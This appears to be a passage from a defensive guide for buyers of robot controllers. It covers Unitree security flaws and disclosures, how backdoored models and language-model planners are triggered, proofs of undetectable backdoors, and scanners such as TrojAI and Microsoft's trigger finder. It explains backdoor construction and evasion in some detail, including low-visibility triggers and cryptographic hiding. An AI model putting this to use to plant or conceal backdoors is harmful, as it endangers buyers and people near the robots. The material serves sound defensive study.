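The press called this a backdoor, in the older sense of a hidden way into a computer. Makris told Axios (*Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, 2025) that he couldn't say whether Unitree had intended it for surveillance or had been careless. Axios called the flaw critical, while AHA! gave it a provisional severity score of 6.1 out of 10, partly because an attacker needed a valid key.

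In December 2023, Unitree received a message on Twitter about a suspected backdoor. It revoked the key two days after the researchers published their findings in March 2025. Unitree told Axios that hackers had illegally obtained the key, that it had shut the service down, and that its newer models were unaffected. AHA! still advises owners to disable the service on the robot itself, because the problem would return if Unitree issued another key.

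In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) examined a newer Unitree model, the G1 humanoid, and found that it sent a report on its condition to outside servers every 300 seconds. He found no notice to the owner and no way to opt out. The update service also kept a connection open through which the robot could receive commands. All G1s shared one key for part of the protection on their settings, and the paper lists update packages as unverified. It still rates the robot's security B+ overall, and no attempt to break one layer of its encryption succeeded.

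The audit also describes the G1 as a surveillance device that sends out sound and pictures, which goes further than its evidence. The captured messages contained battery levels, joint positions, temperatures and similar data. Over ten minutes, the robot sent about 215,000 bytes to two servers, or roughly 2.9 kilobits a second, far too little for live video. The audit quotes a rate of about 1 megabit a second to the main server, which would have meant about 77 million bytes over the same ten minutes. It does show that the robot has the equipment and software to stream sound and video, so buyers should treat streaming as something the robot could do.

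Unitree replied on 29 September 2025. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025) reports the company as saying that its robots work offline by default, that owners must authorise an internet connection, and that connected robots send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the local region. Mayoral-Vilches had said the servers were in China, although the settings he recovered list one address for China and another for everywhere else. A buyer can settle such disagreements by recording a robot's traffic on their own network.

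The same reply covered a separate Bluetooth flaw that Makris and Finisterre had disclosed nine days earlier. The flaw gave an attacker full control of four Unitree models, and an infected robot could compromise others nearby, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. Unitree said it had fixed most of the reported problems.

### The G1 flaws of August 2026

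On 27 August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme described two more ways to take full control of the computer that runs the G1 EDU's movements. The G1 EDU is a separate model from the standard G1. One attack works over a network, and the other starts within Bluetooth range and needs no pairing. Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that he reproduced the flaws on four robots with firmware versions from 1.4.5 to 1.5.2.

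The Bluetooth attack also depended on Unitree's cloud service, which would give a robot's secret key to any Unitree account without checking who owned the robot. A compromised G1 could then attack another within range. Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room (The Hacker News, *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026), so nobody knows how far it would spread through a working fleet.

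Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published. The check stopped the attack he had demonstrated, but someone who already had a robot's key, or an account linked to the robot, could still use the remaining flaws. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree's firmware 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, reportedly blocks the attack. Laflamme praised the company's quick response but had not checked the fix. A buyer should therefore ask for that version or later and have someone test it, whatever the maker's legal duties to supply updates.

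Laflamme took about three months to find a way in, according to Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026). Few buyers will spend that long on an inspection, so they also need to know how well a maker deals with flaws that other people find. Modern Robotics & A.I. cites a public database that, in November 2026, contained 255 records of flaws specific to robots. Only 127 of these (about 50%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the records for AI software.

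In *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad*, Piacente relays advice from Mayoral-Vilches and his colleagues for organisations that use the G1. The advice includes keeping the robots off critical networks and requiring signed firmware. Both precautions would also suit robots from other makers.

### An acceptance record

The record below is for the Porter 2, a fictional warehouse robot that uses a VLA model to lift boxes from shelves. The buyer plans to run 10,000 of them.

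| Item | What the supplier provided | What the buyer found | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | Publisher, version and hash | The buyer's own download has the same hash. The publisher doesn't disclose all its training data. | Pass, with an open risk |
| Datasets | 10,000 recordings, each with a hash, date and named operator | All hashes match. The supplier's staff made every recording, and a reviewer replayed 500. | Pass, with an open risk |
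| Training code | A signed list of 212 components | A second party compared them with the developers' copies and found no differences. | Pass |
| Finished weights | A signature and the hash logged as training ended | Both match. Two named people could write to the file, and the log shows no later change. | Pass |
| Network design | The published design | The second party built the network from it and loaded the weights. | Pass |
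| Conversion | A signed file, ready to install | A subcontractor made the file. Nobody recorded which weights, program or settings it used. | **Fail: stop acceptance** |
| Firmware | Signed updates | The robot rejected an update that the buyer had altered. | Pass |
| Remote services | One support connection, off by default | Two weeks of recorded traffic show no other connection. | Pass |

Because of the conversion failure, the buyer should not accept the controller, even though the file has a valid signature. The signature shows that the supplier sent the file, but nothing shows that the file was made from the weights the buyer checked. The subcontractor could have converted an older model or altered the right one, and all 10,000 robots would run the result. The buyer should convert the checked weights, install the resulting file on a test robot and repeat the acceptance tests. Converting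 the model again won't remove the risks from the undisclosed training data and the 9,500 recordings that nobody replayed, so the robot also needs limits that hold whatever its controller does.

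## Why tests and inspection can miss a trigger

Suppose the buyer of the Porter 2 has redone the conversion and now puts the robot through 10,000 test runs. The controller has a backdoor whose trigger appears by chance once in a million runs. The probability that the trigger appears at least once during the test is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

The buyer has about a 1% chance of seeing the backdoor activate before accepting the controller. The full fleet, at a million runs a day, would encounter the trigger about once a day.

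The buyer would need about three million test runs for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger. The whole fleet could do that many in three days, but a single test robot doing 100 runs a day would take 82 years. A simulator is much faster, but it helps only if the trigger can occur in the simulation.

Even if the trigger did appear, testers could mistake the backdoor's activation for an ordinary failure, because a controller that succeeds 95% of the time without the trigger would still fail about 500 times during the test.

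### What a clean result shows

If an event never happens in n runs, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is no more than about 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three. It works because, if the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n runs is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) and falls to 5% when np is about 3.

After 10,000 runs without a harmful movement, the buyer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.03%. In a fleet that does a million runs a day, a rate just under that would still mean about 300 harmful movements a day.

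The rule also assumes that the test runs are a random sample of the runs the robots will do in service. If the trigger is a blue cup and nobody brings one to the test site, the backdoor won't activate even in ten million test runs, but it could still activate in a warehouse where someone drinks from a blue cup. Similarly, a backdoor triggered by a date next year won't activate in any test this year unless the tester sets the controller's clock forward.

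A failure rate measured in testing is even less informative when somebody can trigger the backdoor on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications withheld from training, but random spot checks will miss unexpected behaviour on rare inputs. The company could plant a backdoor that approves any loan when the applicant changes the last few digits of the amount, then sell that secret to applicants.

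### Searching for the trigger

A tester could try to guess the trigger, but the time needed grows quickly with the number of words in it. Suppose a planner has a vocabulary of 32,000 words and a program can test 1,000 instructions a second. Trying every word takes 32 seconds, and trying every pair takes about 12 days. Testing all 32,000³ (about 3.3 × 10¹³) three-word combinations would take roughly 1,000 years.

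That speed is realistic only for software that reads a planner's output. A physical robot doing 100 runs a day would need 320 days to test the single words alone. Some backdoors also need two kinds of signal at once, such as the word and object that Li and colleagues combined. The tester would then have to try each word with each object.

However, the calculation assumes that only the exact trigger works, and many backdoors can also be set off by other inputs. Even with the Binghamton team's carefully selected triggers, other words produced the malicious plan 2.5% of the time. If that rate held for unusual words in general, a tester who tried 120 of them would have about a 95% chance of exposing the backdoor. The team's test words may not be typical, but trying single words takes so little time that anyone buying a language-model planner should do it.

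### Triggers that look like normal operation

A tester who looks for strange words and objects will miss a trigger that belongs to the robot's ordinary surroundings. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, define an in-distribution trigger as a pattern the environment can produce by itself. In their main example, a controller trained by reward had to cross a small grid to reach a green square without stepping in lava. A river of lava with one gap crossed the grid, which also contained a separate line of three lava squares.

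The trigger was a layout in which the line and the river formed a cross or a T. When that shape appeared, the controller earned a reward only by stepping into one of the lava squares that formed it. After training, the controller reached the goal in 97 of 100 runs without the shape and walked into the lava in 94 of 100 runs with it. The layouts with the trigger were all legitimate, so a filter that looks for abnormal inputs would have no basis for flagging them.

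Ashcraft and Karra also trained four software agents to surround a moving target on a small grid, then retrained one of them to stop a step short. An observer might take that for poor coordination. Ashcraft and Karra suggest that normal-looking triggers are harder to detect, but they did not try any detectors. Such triggers are also risky for the attacker, because an ordinary test may happen to include one. A tester could try every layout of the small grid, but not every arrangement of shelves, boxes and people in a warehouse.

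### The arm's starting position

In *State Backdoor*, the trigger is a slight shift in a robot arm's six joint angles at the start of its task. A test plan that starts every run from the same rest position would never set it off. In the paper's scenario, the attacker is a maintenance technician, who has a legitimate reason to move the joints during calibration.

The team used a search program to find a shift in the arm's starting position that activated the backdoor reliably, did not affect ordinary performance and was too small to attract attention. In 10% of the training demonstrations, they applied this shift and reversed the sign of every recorded action, so that the arm would learn to move the wrong way. They then tested five models on five tasks with a real SO-101 arm. The arm failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of triggered runs. Without the trigger, its success rate was at most 3.7 percentage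 points below that of an untouched model.

These attack figures count every failed task, including those the model would have failed anyway. ACT, one of the untouched models, failed 15% to 20% of the time. In simulation, two compromised models failed less often with the trigger than without it on a set of long tasks. One failed in 43% of runs with the trigger and 54% without it, and the other in 46% and 52%. Either the backdoor did not work on those tasks, or the team scored them differently.

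Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, repeated the attack on recorded data from a similar arm, using one of the five models. With 20% of the demonstrations altered, the attack succeeded on 86% of triggered frames in a sorting task and 74% in a pick-and-place task. This is independent support, although no arm moved in the test. Two of the three detection checks they tried flagged the attack, but both examined the model's response to inputs that already contained the trigger, so an acceptance tester would have to find the trigger before using them.

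Because the attacker needs the shift to be small, the tester can limit the search to starting positions close to the normal one. Setting each of the six joints slightly low, normal or slightly high gives 3⁶, or 729, starting positions. One robot could test these in about a week, but the real trigger might still fall between them.

### The robot's own past actions

A trigger can also be something the robot has just done. *Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2026), a study from Michigan Technological University, had a language model steer a simulated four-legged robot out of a room. At each step the model received a summary of the robot's laser distance readings and a list of its recent actions, and returned one command. A hidden instruction made the model stop the robot if the list contained a clockwise turn, a sidestep to the right and a sidestep to the left, in that order.

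The team tried three robots, three language models and three rooms, with ten trials of each combination. The robot failed to get out in 269 of 270 triggered trials. In the remaining trial, it had left before the team introduced the trigger. Without the trigger, it got out in at least eight of every ten trials.

Those numbers make the experiment look like stronger evidence about real robots than it is. The robot never performed the three actions; the team wrote them into its history by hand. "Turn Clockwise" is also not among the six permitted commands in the paper's example prompt, at least under that name. The results therefore don't show how often the sequence would occur in normal use.

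A tester who thought of this kind of trigger could check short sequences quite easily, because six commands give only 216 sequences of three. But there are about 60 million sequences of ten.

The rule in this study was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a supplier gives a language model, and never in the model's weights. A supplier who provides the controller as an online service can keep those instructions secret, so a buyer should ask to read them.

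### Why nobody can read the rule in the weights

Anyone who saw the Michigan Tech prompt would spot the rule, because it is written in English. A rule in ordinary software is also fairly easy to find. The program contains a branch, a line that does one thing if a condition is true and another if it is false. An inspector can search for branches that depend on a date or a password.

A rule that a network has learned is spread across its weights, so inspectors can't find it in a single line of code. The program that runs the network performs the same kinds of calculation on every input, whether or not the trigger is present, and the weights that produce the planted behaviour may also contribute to the network's normal behaviour.

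Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some networks, no practical tool, present or future, can detect a hidden backdoor, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

### Two meanings of "undetectable"

They define a backdoor as a pair of programs. The first, a dishonest training program, produces a model and a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly, so that the model gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored model from one that an honest trainer would have produced. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that represents the size of the problem.

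More exactly, let D be any efficient program that examines a model and answers 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if the difference

|Pr[D(honest model) = 1] − Pr[D(dishonest model) = 1]|

is negligible, which means that as n grows it eventually becomes smaller than 1/n, 1/n², and 1 divided by any other fixed power of n. In other words, the detector does almost no better than guessing.

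The definition has two versions, which differ in what the detector has access to. In black-box undetectability, the detector can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, like a buyer who tests a controller without opening the file. In white-box undetectability, it also receives the full description of the model, including every weight, like a buyer who inspects the file as well.

### A backdoor that no test can find

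The black-box construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which suppliers also use to sign files. The attacker treats one part of the input as a message and another part, such as the last digits of some numbers, as space for a signature. A signature checker inside the network runs alongside the original classifier and sets the output if the signature is valid.

The network contains only the public key. Without the private key, no efficient program can find even one input on which the compromised classifier and the original disagree. Even someone who has collected many triggered inputs can't make a new one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse) exist. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

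Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker from someone who reads the network. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) say in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that such an inspector would easily discover it. The inspector still could not produce an input that sets it off, and would have to reject the model because of its structure alone. Rebuilding the network from its published design would also leave out an added checker.

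### Backdoors that survive a full inspection

The white-box constructions apply to two simple types of network, each with a single hidden layer. One uses random Fourier features. It calculates

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where x is the input. The trainer draws the numbers in gᵢ and bᵢ at random and leaves them alone, so only the weights wᵢ come from training.

A cosine of this form repeats whenever the number in the brackets rises by 1, and changes sign whenever it rises by one half. The attacker picks a secret key k, then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding k to any input reverses the sign of nearly every term in the sum, so the classifier gives the opposite answer. For example, if the number in the brackets is 0.1 and adding k raises it to 3.6, the cosine goes from 0.81 to −0.81.

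An inspector can see every gᵢ, so these numbers have to look random. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient program can distinguish them from truly random numbers if a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. That problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers already rely on lattice problems for encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

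The other network uses ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The attacker makes the random weights vary slightly more than usual along a secret direction that involves only a few of the inputs. Finding that direction is a case of the sparse principal component analysis problem. This problem is assumed to be hard because the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of fully connected points hidden in a random graph, is also assumed to be hard.

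In both constructions, the attacker changes only the random numbers, leaving the data intact and running the training program exactly as the customer specified. One weakness is that the same key works on every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the Fourier version of the backdoor with two standard numerical libraries, showing that an attacker would not need special cryptographic software (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026). Their model has no branch that checks for the key, so an auditor would not find a suspicious line of code. Their statistical tests found no evidence of a difference between clean and compromised models. However, a finite set of tests can't prove that a backdoor is undetectable, and the team did not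 try to reproduce the underlying hardness proof.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether white-box undetectability was possible for networks in general. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues gave a partial answer in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). They consider a supplier who trains a network by any method and then obfuscates it, rewriting it so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand how it works. An honest supplier might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data.

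Their proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that no efficient test can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same size and behaviour. The supplier converts the network into a circuit of simple logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. If this form of obfuscation and one-way functions both exist, a dishonest supplier can add a backdoor that stays hidden even from a buyer who has all the weights. Unlike the key in the Fourier construction, the triggers can't be copied from examples.

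Words have no last digits to alter, so the version for language models also assumes that the attacker has a steganographic function, a way to hide a message inside ordinary-looking text.

Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) says the constructions remain far from practical because the obfuscation is so inefficient. The proof also works only if honest suppliers obfuscate their models too, since otherwise the obfuscation itself would be suspicious. A robot buyer can avoid this kind of backdoor by refusing obfuscated controllers.

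### How far the proofs reach

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". They show that no efficient detector can be guaranteed to catch every backdoor. Such a detector would catch the Fourier backdoor, and so solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

Practical scanners may still find many backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues say that backdoors made by poisoning the training data probably don't meet their definition of undetectable, because earlier researchers found statistical traces of them. Most of the robot attacks described so far used altered data or rewards, and none has been proven undetectable.

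The networks in the white-box proofs also have little in common with a VLA model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that they have a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, which gives the detector a clear standard for a clean network. A VLA model has many trained layers and no such standard.

The triggers would also be awkward to use on a robot, because they are precise numerical changes to the input. An attacker who can alter the data between the camera and the controller could make such a change, but putting a mug on a table wouldn't give them control over the last digit of every pixel. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a damaged message, could help a signature trigger survive some noise, but nobody in this line of work has tried such a trigger on a robot.

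In 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues extended the proofs to networks with many layers. The proofs require that the first layer be a random matrix that compresses the input and never changes during training, and that the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The attacker chooses a secret list z of 1s and −1s, and draws the matrix so that multiplying it by z gives almost zero. Adding z to an input changes it considerably but leaves the output nearly the same, so the attacker can make one input pass for another. Even a detector with unlimited computing power would do only slightly better than guessing whether a network has this backdoor, and its advantage shrinks as the first layer compresses more.

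Bogdanov and colleagues also report a flaw in the earlier work, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. An outsider without the key can fool the Fourier network more effectively than the attacker can with the key, so that backdoor gives the attacker no special power.

Eggen and colleagues built a backdoor in a more practical setting, using two modern image classifiers, ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer. They found a direction in the internal signals that the network already used to separate two classes, then amplified it by changing only the output layer. The backdoor survived all five defences they tried, unless the defence also made the model unusable. They conjecture, without proof, that an inspector with no clean model for comparison could not detect it in practice. A hash check would reveal the change if someone made it after training ended.

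### Verified training and added noise

A buyer who can't count on finding a backdoor can instead try to prevent it or make it harmless without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss two main ways to do this.

One defense is verified training, in which the supplier gives the buyer a mathematical proof that the agreed training program ran correctly. The buyer can check the proof without repeating the training. Because the white-box backdoors can be planted by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, the proof has to cover those numbers too. The buyer could supply them, the supplier could prove that they were properly drawn, or several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest.

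Producing the proof takes the supplier much more work than the training. A more serious limit is that the proof suits a customer who knows exactly what to train and only needs to rent computing power. Most robot buyers also rely on the supplier to choose the data and the training method, so a supplier could prove that it had trained a controller correctly even if three of the 10,000 recordings it used were poisoned.

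The other approach is to run the model on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and average the results. Suppose the input is a single number, the model's output lies between −1 and 1, and the average covers every input within 10 of the real one. The ranges around 100 and 101 overlap by 95%. Even if the original model jumps from −1 to 1 between those two inputs, the averaged outputs can differ by at most 0.1, so a trigger that changes the input by 1 would have almost no effect.

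This works only if the noise is much larger than the change that the trigger makes, and a red mug in front of a robot's camera changes the image a lot. An attacker who knows how much noise the buyer adds can choose a bigger trigger, and adding more noise makes the model worse at its job. Averaging also suits a classifier better than a controller. If half of the noisy copies lead a robot to pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, averaging the movements steers the robot straight into it.

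The noise must also reach the input that carries the trigger. *State Backdoor* tested a different way of removing fine detail, compressing the camera images to 50% quality, and the attack still succeeded 86% of the time because the trigger was in the joint angles. Noise in the joint readings might work better against such a small shift, but the paper did not test that, and an arm needs accurate joint readings to do precise work.

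## Scanning a model before accepting it

A scanner checks a finished model for signs of a backdoor, so the buyer doesn't have to wait for the trigger to turn up in a test. No scanner can be guaranteed to catch every backdoor, and the scans a buyer can run depend on what the supplier hands over.

| What the buyer holds | What the buyer can do | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to an online service only | Submit rare words, dates and unusual starting positions, and compare the outputs | Finds only triggers that somebody thinks to try |
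| The weights and some ordinary inputs | Search for an input that forces a particular output (trigger inversion) or, in a language model, for memorised training text | Can be slow on large models and can report triggers that nobody planted |
| The weights and the base model | Subtract one set of weights from the other and examine the difference | Misses a backdoor that was already in the base model |
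| The weights and many similar models, known to be clean or backdoored | Train a program to tell the two groups apart by their weights (weight analysis) | Few buyers have such a collection |
| The training data | Look for rare words and odd recordings | The supplier may have left the bad recordings out |

A buyer who has the training data should search it first, because some searches take very little work. In the smolVLA experiment, a word count would have shown that "!Imperio" appeared in only three of 323 episodes. The purchase contract should also guarantee access to the weights, since a buyer who can only query an online service can't run most of the scans below.

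### Weight analysis

Training a backdoor into a network changes its weights, and weight analysis tests whether those changes leave a statistical trace. The scanner never has to run the suspect model. Reese and colleagues describe several versions from the TrojAI programme, most of which follow the same steps:

1. Collect many models of the same kind, some clean and some with known backdoors.
2. For each layer of each model, calculate summary figures, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread.
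3. Train a small classifier to predict from these figures which models have backdoors.
4. Calculate the same figures for the suspect model and give them to the classifier, which returns a probability.

The programme eventually judged detectors mainly by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

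A network's internal units can change places without affecting its behaviour, so equivalent weights may sit in different positions in two models. Sorting the weights in each layer corrects for this. On one set of small image classifiers, each trained from its own random starting weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But on a set of classifiers fine-tuned from existing models, it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80, probably because the positions already matched and sorting removed that information.

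Subtracting the base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned model leaves only what the fine-tuning changed. Reese and colleagues say that a shared base model made detection significantly easier. A buyer already needs the base model's name and hash to check provenance, and can therefore use them to improve the scan too.

A team from the University of California, San Diego, found a test that can work without a collection of models. If a trigger forces the same output whatever the input, the last layer's weights for that output tend to add up to an unusually large number. Suppose a classifier has five outputs, with sums of 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.3 and 9.2. Dixon's Q-test, a standard check for one outlier in a small sample, divides the gap between the suspect value and the nearest other value by the whole range. Here that is (9.2 − 4.3)/(9.2 − 3.9), or 0.92. With five values, anything above 0.71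 is an outlier at 95% confidence. The natural variation in the sums depends on the network's design and its data, so a collection of known models still helps set the threshold.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from an output to an input that would force it. Suppose a small robot steers by four light readings, x₁ to x₄, and turns in the direction with the highest score:

left = 2x₁

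straight = 2x₂

right = 2x₃ + 10x₄

In normal use, one of the first three readings is 1 and the other two are 0. The fourth sensor faces a dark corner and always reads 0, so the robot steers correctly in every ordinary test. For each output, the scanner looks for the smallest increase in the readings that forces that output on every normal input.

| Output to force | Reading to raise | Smallest increase that always works |
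| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | x₁ | Just over 1 |
| Straight | x₂ | Just over 1 |
| Right | x₄ | Just over 0.2 |

When x₂ is 1, for example, "straight" scores 2. The scanner has to raise x₁ by more than 1 to make "left" win, but it only has to raise x₄ by slightly more than 0.2 to make "right" win. That is about a fifth of the change needed for the other outputs, so the scanner flags "right" and reports x₄ as the likely trigger. A tester can then shine a light on the fourth sensor and see what the robot does.

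A real image classifier has thousands of inputs and many layers, so nobody can work out the answer from its formula. The scanner starts with a trial pattern and calculates how much each score would rise if each input rose slightly. It then repeatedly adjusts the pattern in the direction that best raises the target score, with a penalty for large patterns. In the example, a small rise in x₄ adds five times as much to the score for "right" as the same rise in x₃, so the scanner concentrates on changing x₄.

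The penalty helps only if the trigger is small. TrojAI's testers also planted triggers that tinted the whole image, and others that worked on only one class of object or in one part of the image. A search for a small patch that works on every image could miss all of these.

The number of searches also depends on how many outputs the model can produce. A classifier with ten classes needs ten searches, while a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 words would need 32,000 for the first word of its reply alone. A controller that outputs movements has no short list of classes, so the tester has to decide which movements would be dangerous and search for those.

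### How TrojAI tested its scanners

In TrojAI's test scenario, a buyer receives a finished model from an outside developer and has to decide whether to trust it. The US standards institute, NIST, and its partners built 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with 9 billion weights.

In a typical round, NIST gave the research teams one set of models to learn from and kept a second set hidden. The teams submitted their detectors as finished programs, which NIST ran on machines with no network connection, so no team could examine the hidden models by hand. A team could resubmit about every 12 hours and gradually tune its detector to the hidden set, so NIST kept a third set to measure how much teams did this. In later rounds, NIST released fewer models to learn from, in some cases only one clean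 and one backdoored.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in these rounds, especially as the models got larger. Weight analysis was much faster and did best on small models, when the teams had reference models for comparison.

Weight analysis was harder on large models because a backdoor can be spread across more weights. Suppose a backdoor has to add 10 to an output's score. In a small network, this might mean changing ten weights by 1 each, which would stand out. In a large one, it could mean changing 10,000 weights by 0.001 each, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. A larger model also yields more summary figures, so the classifier needs more examples to learn which ones matter. In one test with the same data and type of trigger, detection became less accurate as the models grew, although Reese and colleagues warn that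 differences between network designs may explain part of the trend.

### Controllers trained by reward

Two rounds in 2023 used controllers trained to cross a small grid without stepping into lava. In the first, LavaWorld, the trigger was an artificial change to all the numbers the controller received. In the second, Randomized LavaWorld, the trigger was a cross of five lava squares that could occur naturally, an idea from Ashcraft and Karra. In both rounds, the trigger made the controller walk into the lava. The table gives the AUC of two weight-analysis methods and of the best competing detector in the same comparison.

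| Round | Summary figures for each layer | Linear classifier on selected weights | Best competing detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LavaWorld | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The models in the second round were about 200 times larger than those in the first, at roughly 69 megabytes each compared with 0.3, and weight analysis is done without the trigger. The lower scores in the second round therefore don't show that natural-looking triggers are harder to find. Even the larger models are tiny beside a VLA model with billions of weights. The teams also had more than 200 labelled controllers to learn from in each round, whereas a robot buyer may have only the one they are considering.

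The programme added two harder rounds in 2024, which these scores don't cover. In one, the controller had to remember an object it had seen earlier, and the trigger was a pattern of wall colours. The other simulated a wheeled robot that used laser ranging to reach a target and avoid an obstacle while other objects wandered nearby. If those objects moved into certain positions around the robot, such as flanking or following it, the robot drove at the obstacle instead. In a real warehouse, a few people walking in formation might be able to set off a backdoor like this.

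### Shortcuts that look like backdoors

A clean model can also fail a scan. Suppose a robot was trained in a warehouse where yellow tape always marked the places to stop. It might learn to stop for the tape and ignore every other cue. A scanner would find that a small yellow strip forces the robot to stop, the same result it would give if someone had planted the behaviour. This is an example of the "natural" trojans that Reese and colleagues describe.

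Clean networks also have adversarial examples, small changes to an input, found after training, that produce a wrong answer. TrojAI's testers trained their models to resist such changes and aimed for high accuracy, so that planted triggers would stand out. The research teams still had to filter out false alarms. A commercial controller may not have been trained this way, so it could well produce more of them.

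A false alarm of this kind is still worth investigating. If a strip of tape can make a robot do something dangerous, the buyer needs to know, whether or not anyone intended it.

The programme also found that a method that works on one kind of model often fails on another. The linear classifier that scored 1.00 on LavaWorld scored 0.52 on a set of object detectors, barely better than guessing, while the best competing detector reached 0.93. The method based on summary figures scored 0.99 in the first malware-detection round and 0.72 in the third. A buyer should therefore ask for a scanner's results on models of the same kind and about the same size as the one being bought.

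### Microsoft's scanner for language models

TrojAI's testers planted the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" in a language model. The model memorised the poisoned text and began completing the phrase whenever it was given the word "mercury". A team at Microsoft has since built a scanner that relies on this kind of memorisation.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues first give the suspect model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat, and let it continue. They repeat this with 510 settings. A backdoored model often writes examples from the data used to plant the backdoor. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the task.

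The scanner picks out strings that recur in these outputs and puts each one in front of a few ordinary requests. It then gives each candidate a score, which is lower for more suspicious strings. Leaving out corrections for empty and repetitive replies, the score is the average over those requests of:

γA + δH − ζD

A is the attention from the request's words to the candidate, or how much the candidate influences the way the model processes those words. It tends to be low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the rest of the text. H is the entropy of the reply, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next word. H is 4.6 if 100 words are equally likely and close to zero when one fixed reply is almost certain. D measures how unlikely the model's usual reply has become. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each sign.

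Finally, the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's replies. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger. The main trigger in the tests was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which the models read as five pieces. In the smallest model, a single piece activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the text made little difference.

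Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, with 270 million to 14 billion weights, and 13 clean ones. They had made 45 of the backdoored models themselves. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed hostile reply (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code, and it raised no false alarms.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would pass all 13 about 51% of the time, and the result is consistent with a true rate as high as 21%. The training data also made the test easier than many real cases would be. Half of the examples contained the trigger, compared with 1% or less in several of the robot attacks, and a model probably memorises less of a trigger that appears only a few times in its training data.

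The scanner doesn't require advance knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour, but the team chose different constants and a different final test for each task. For insecure code, the final test was a program that looks for security holes. Someone scanning a robot planner would need a test that detects dangerous plans.

Two earlier scanners did worse on the same models. ICLScan, which must be given the planted behaviour, caught from none to two thirds of the models, depending on the family. BAIT, which reconstructs the planted reply instead of the trigger, did better but did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest model. BAIT's exact rates are doubtful because they don't match the stated number of models. For instance, a rate of 0.923 is 12 out of 13, but the family had only 12 models.

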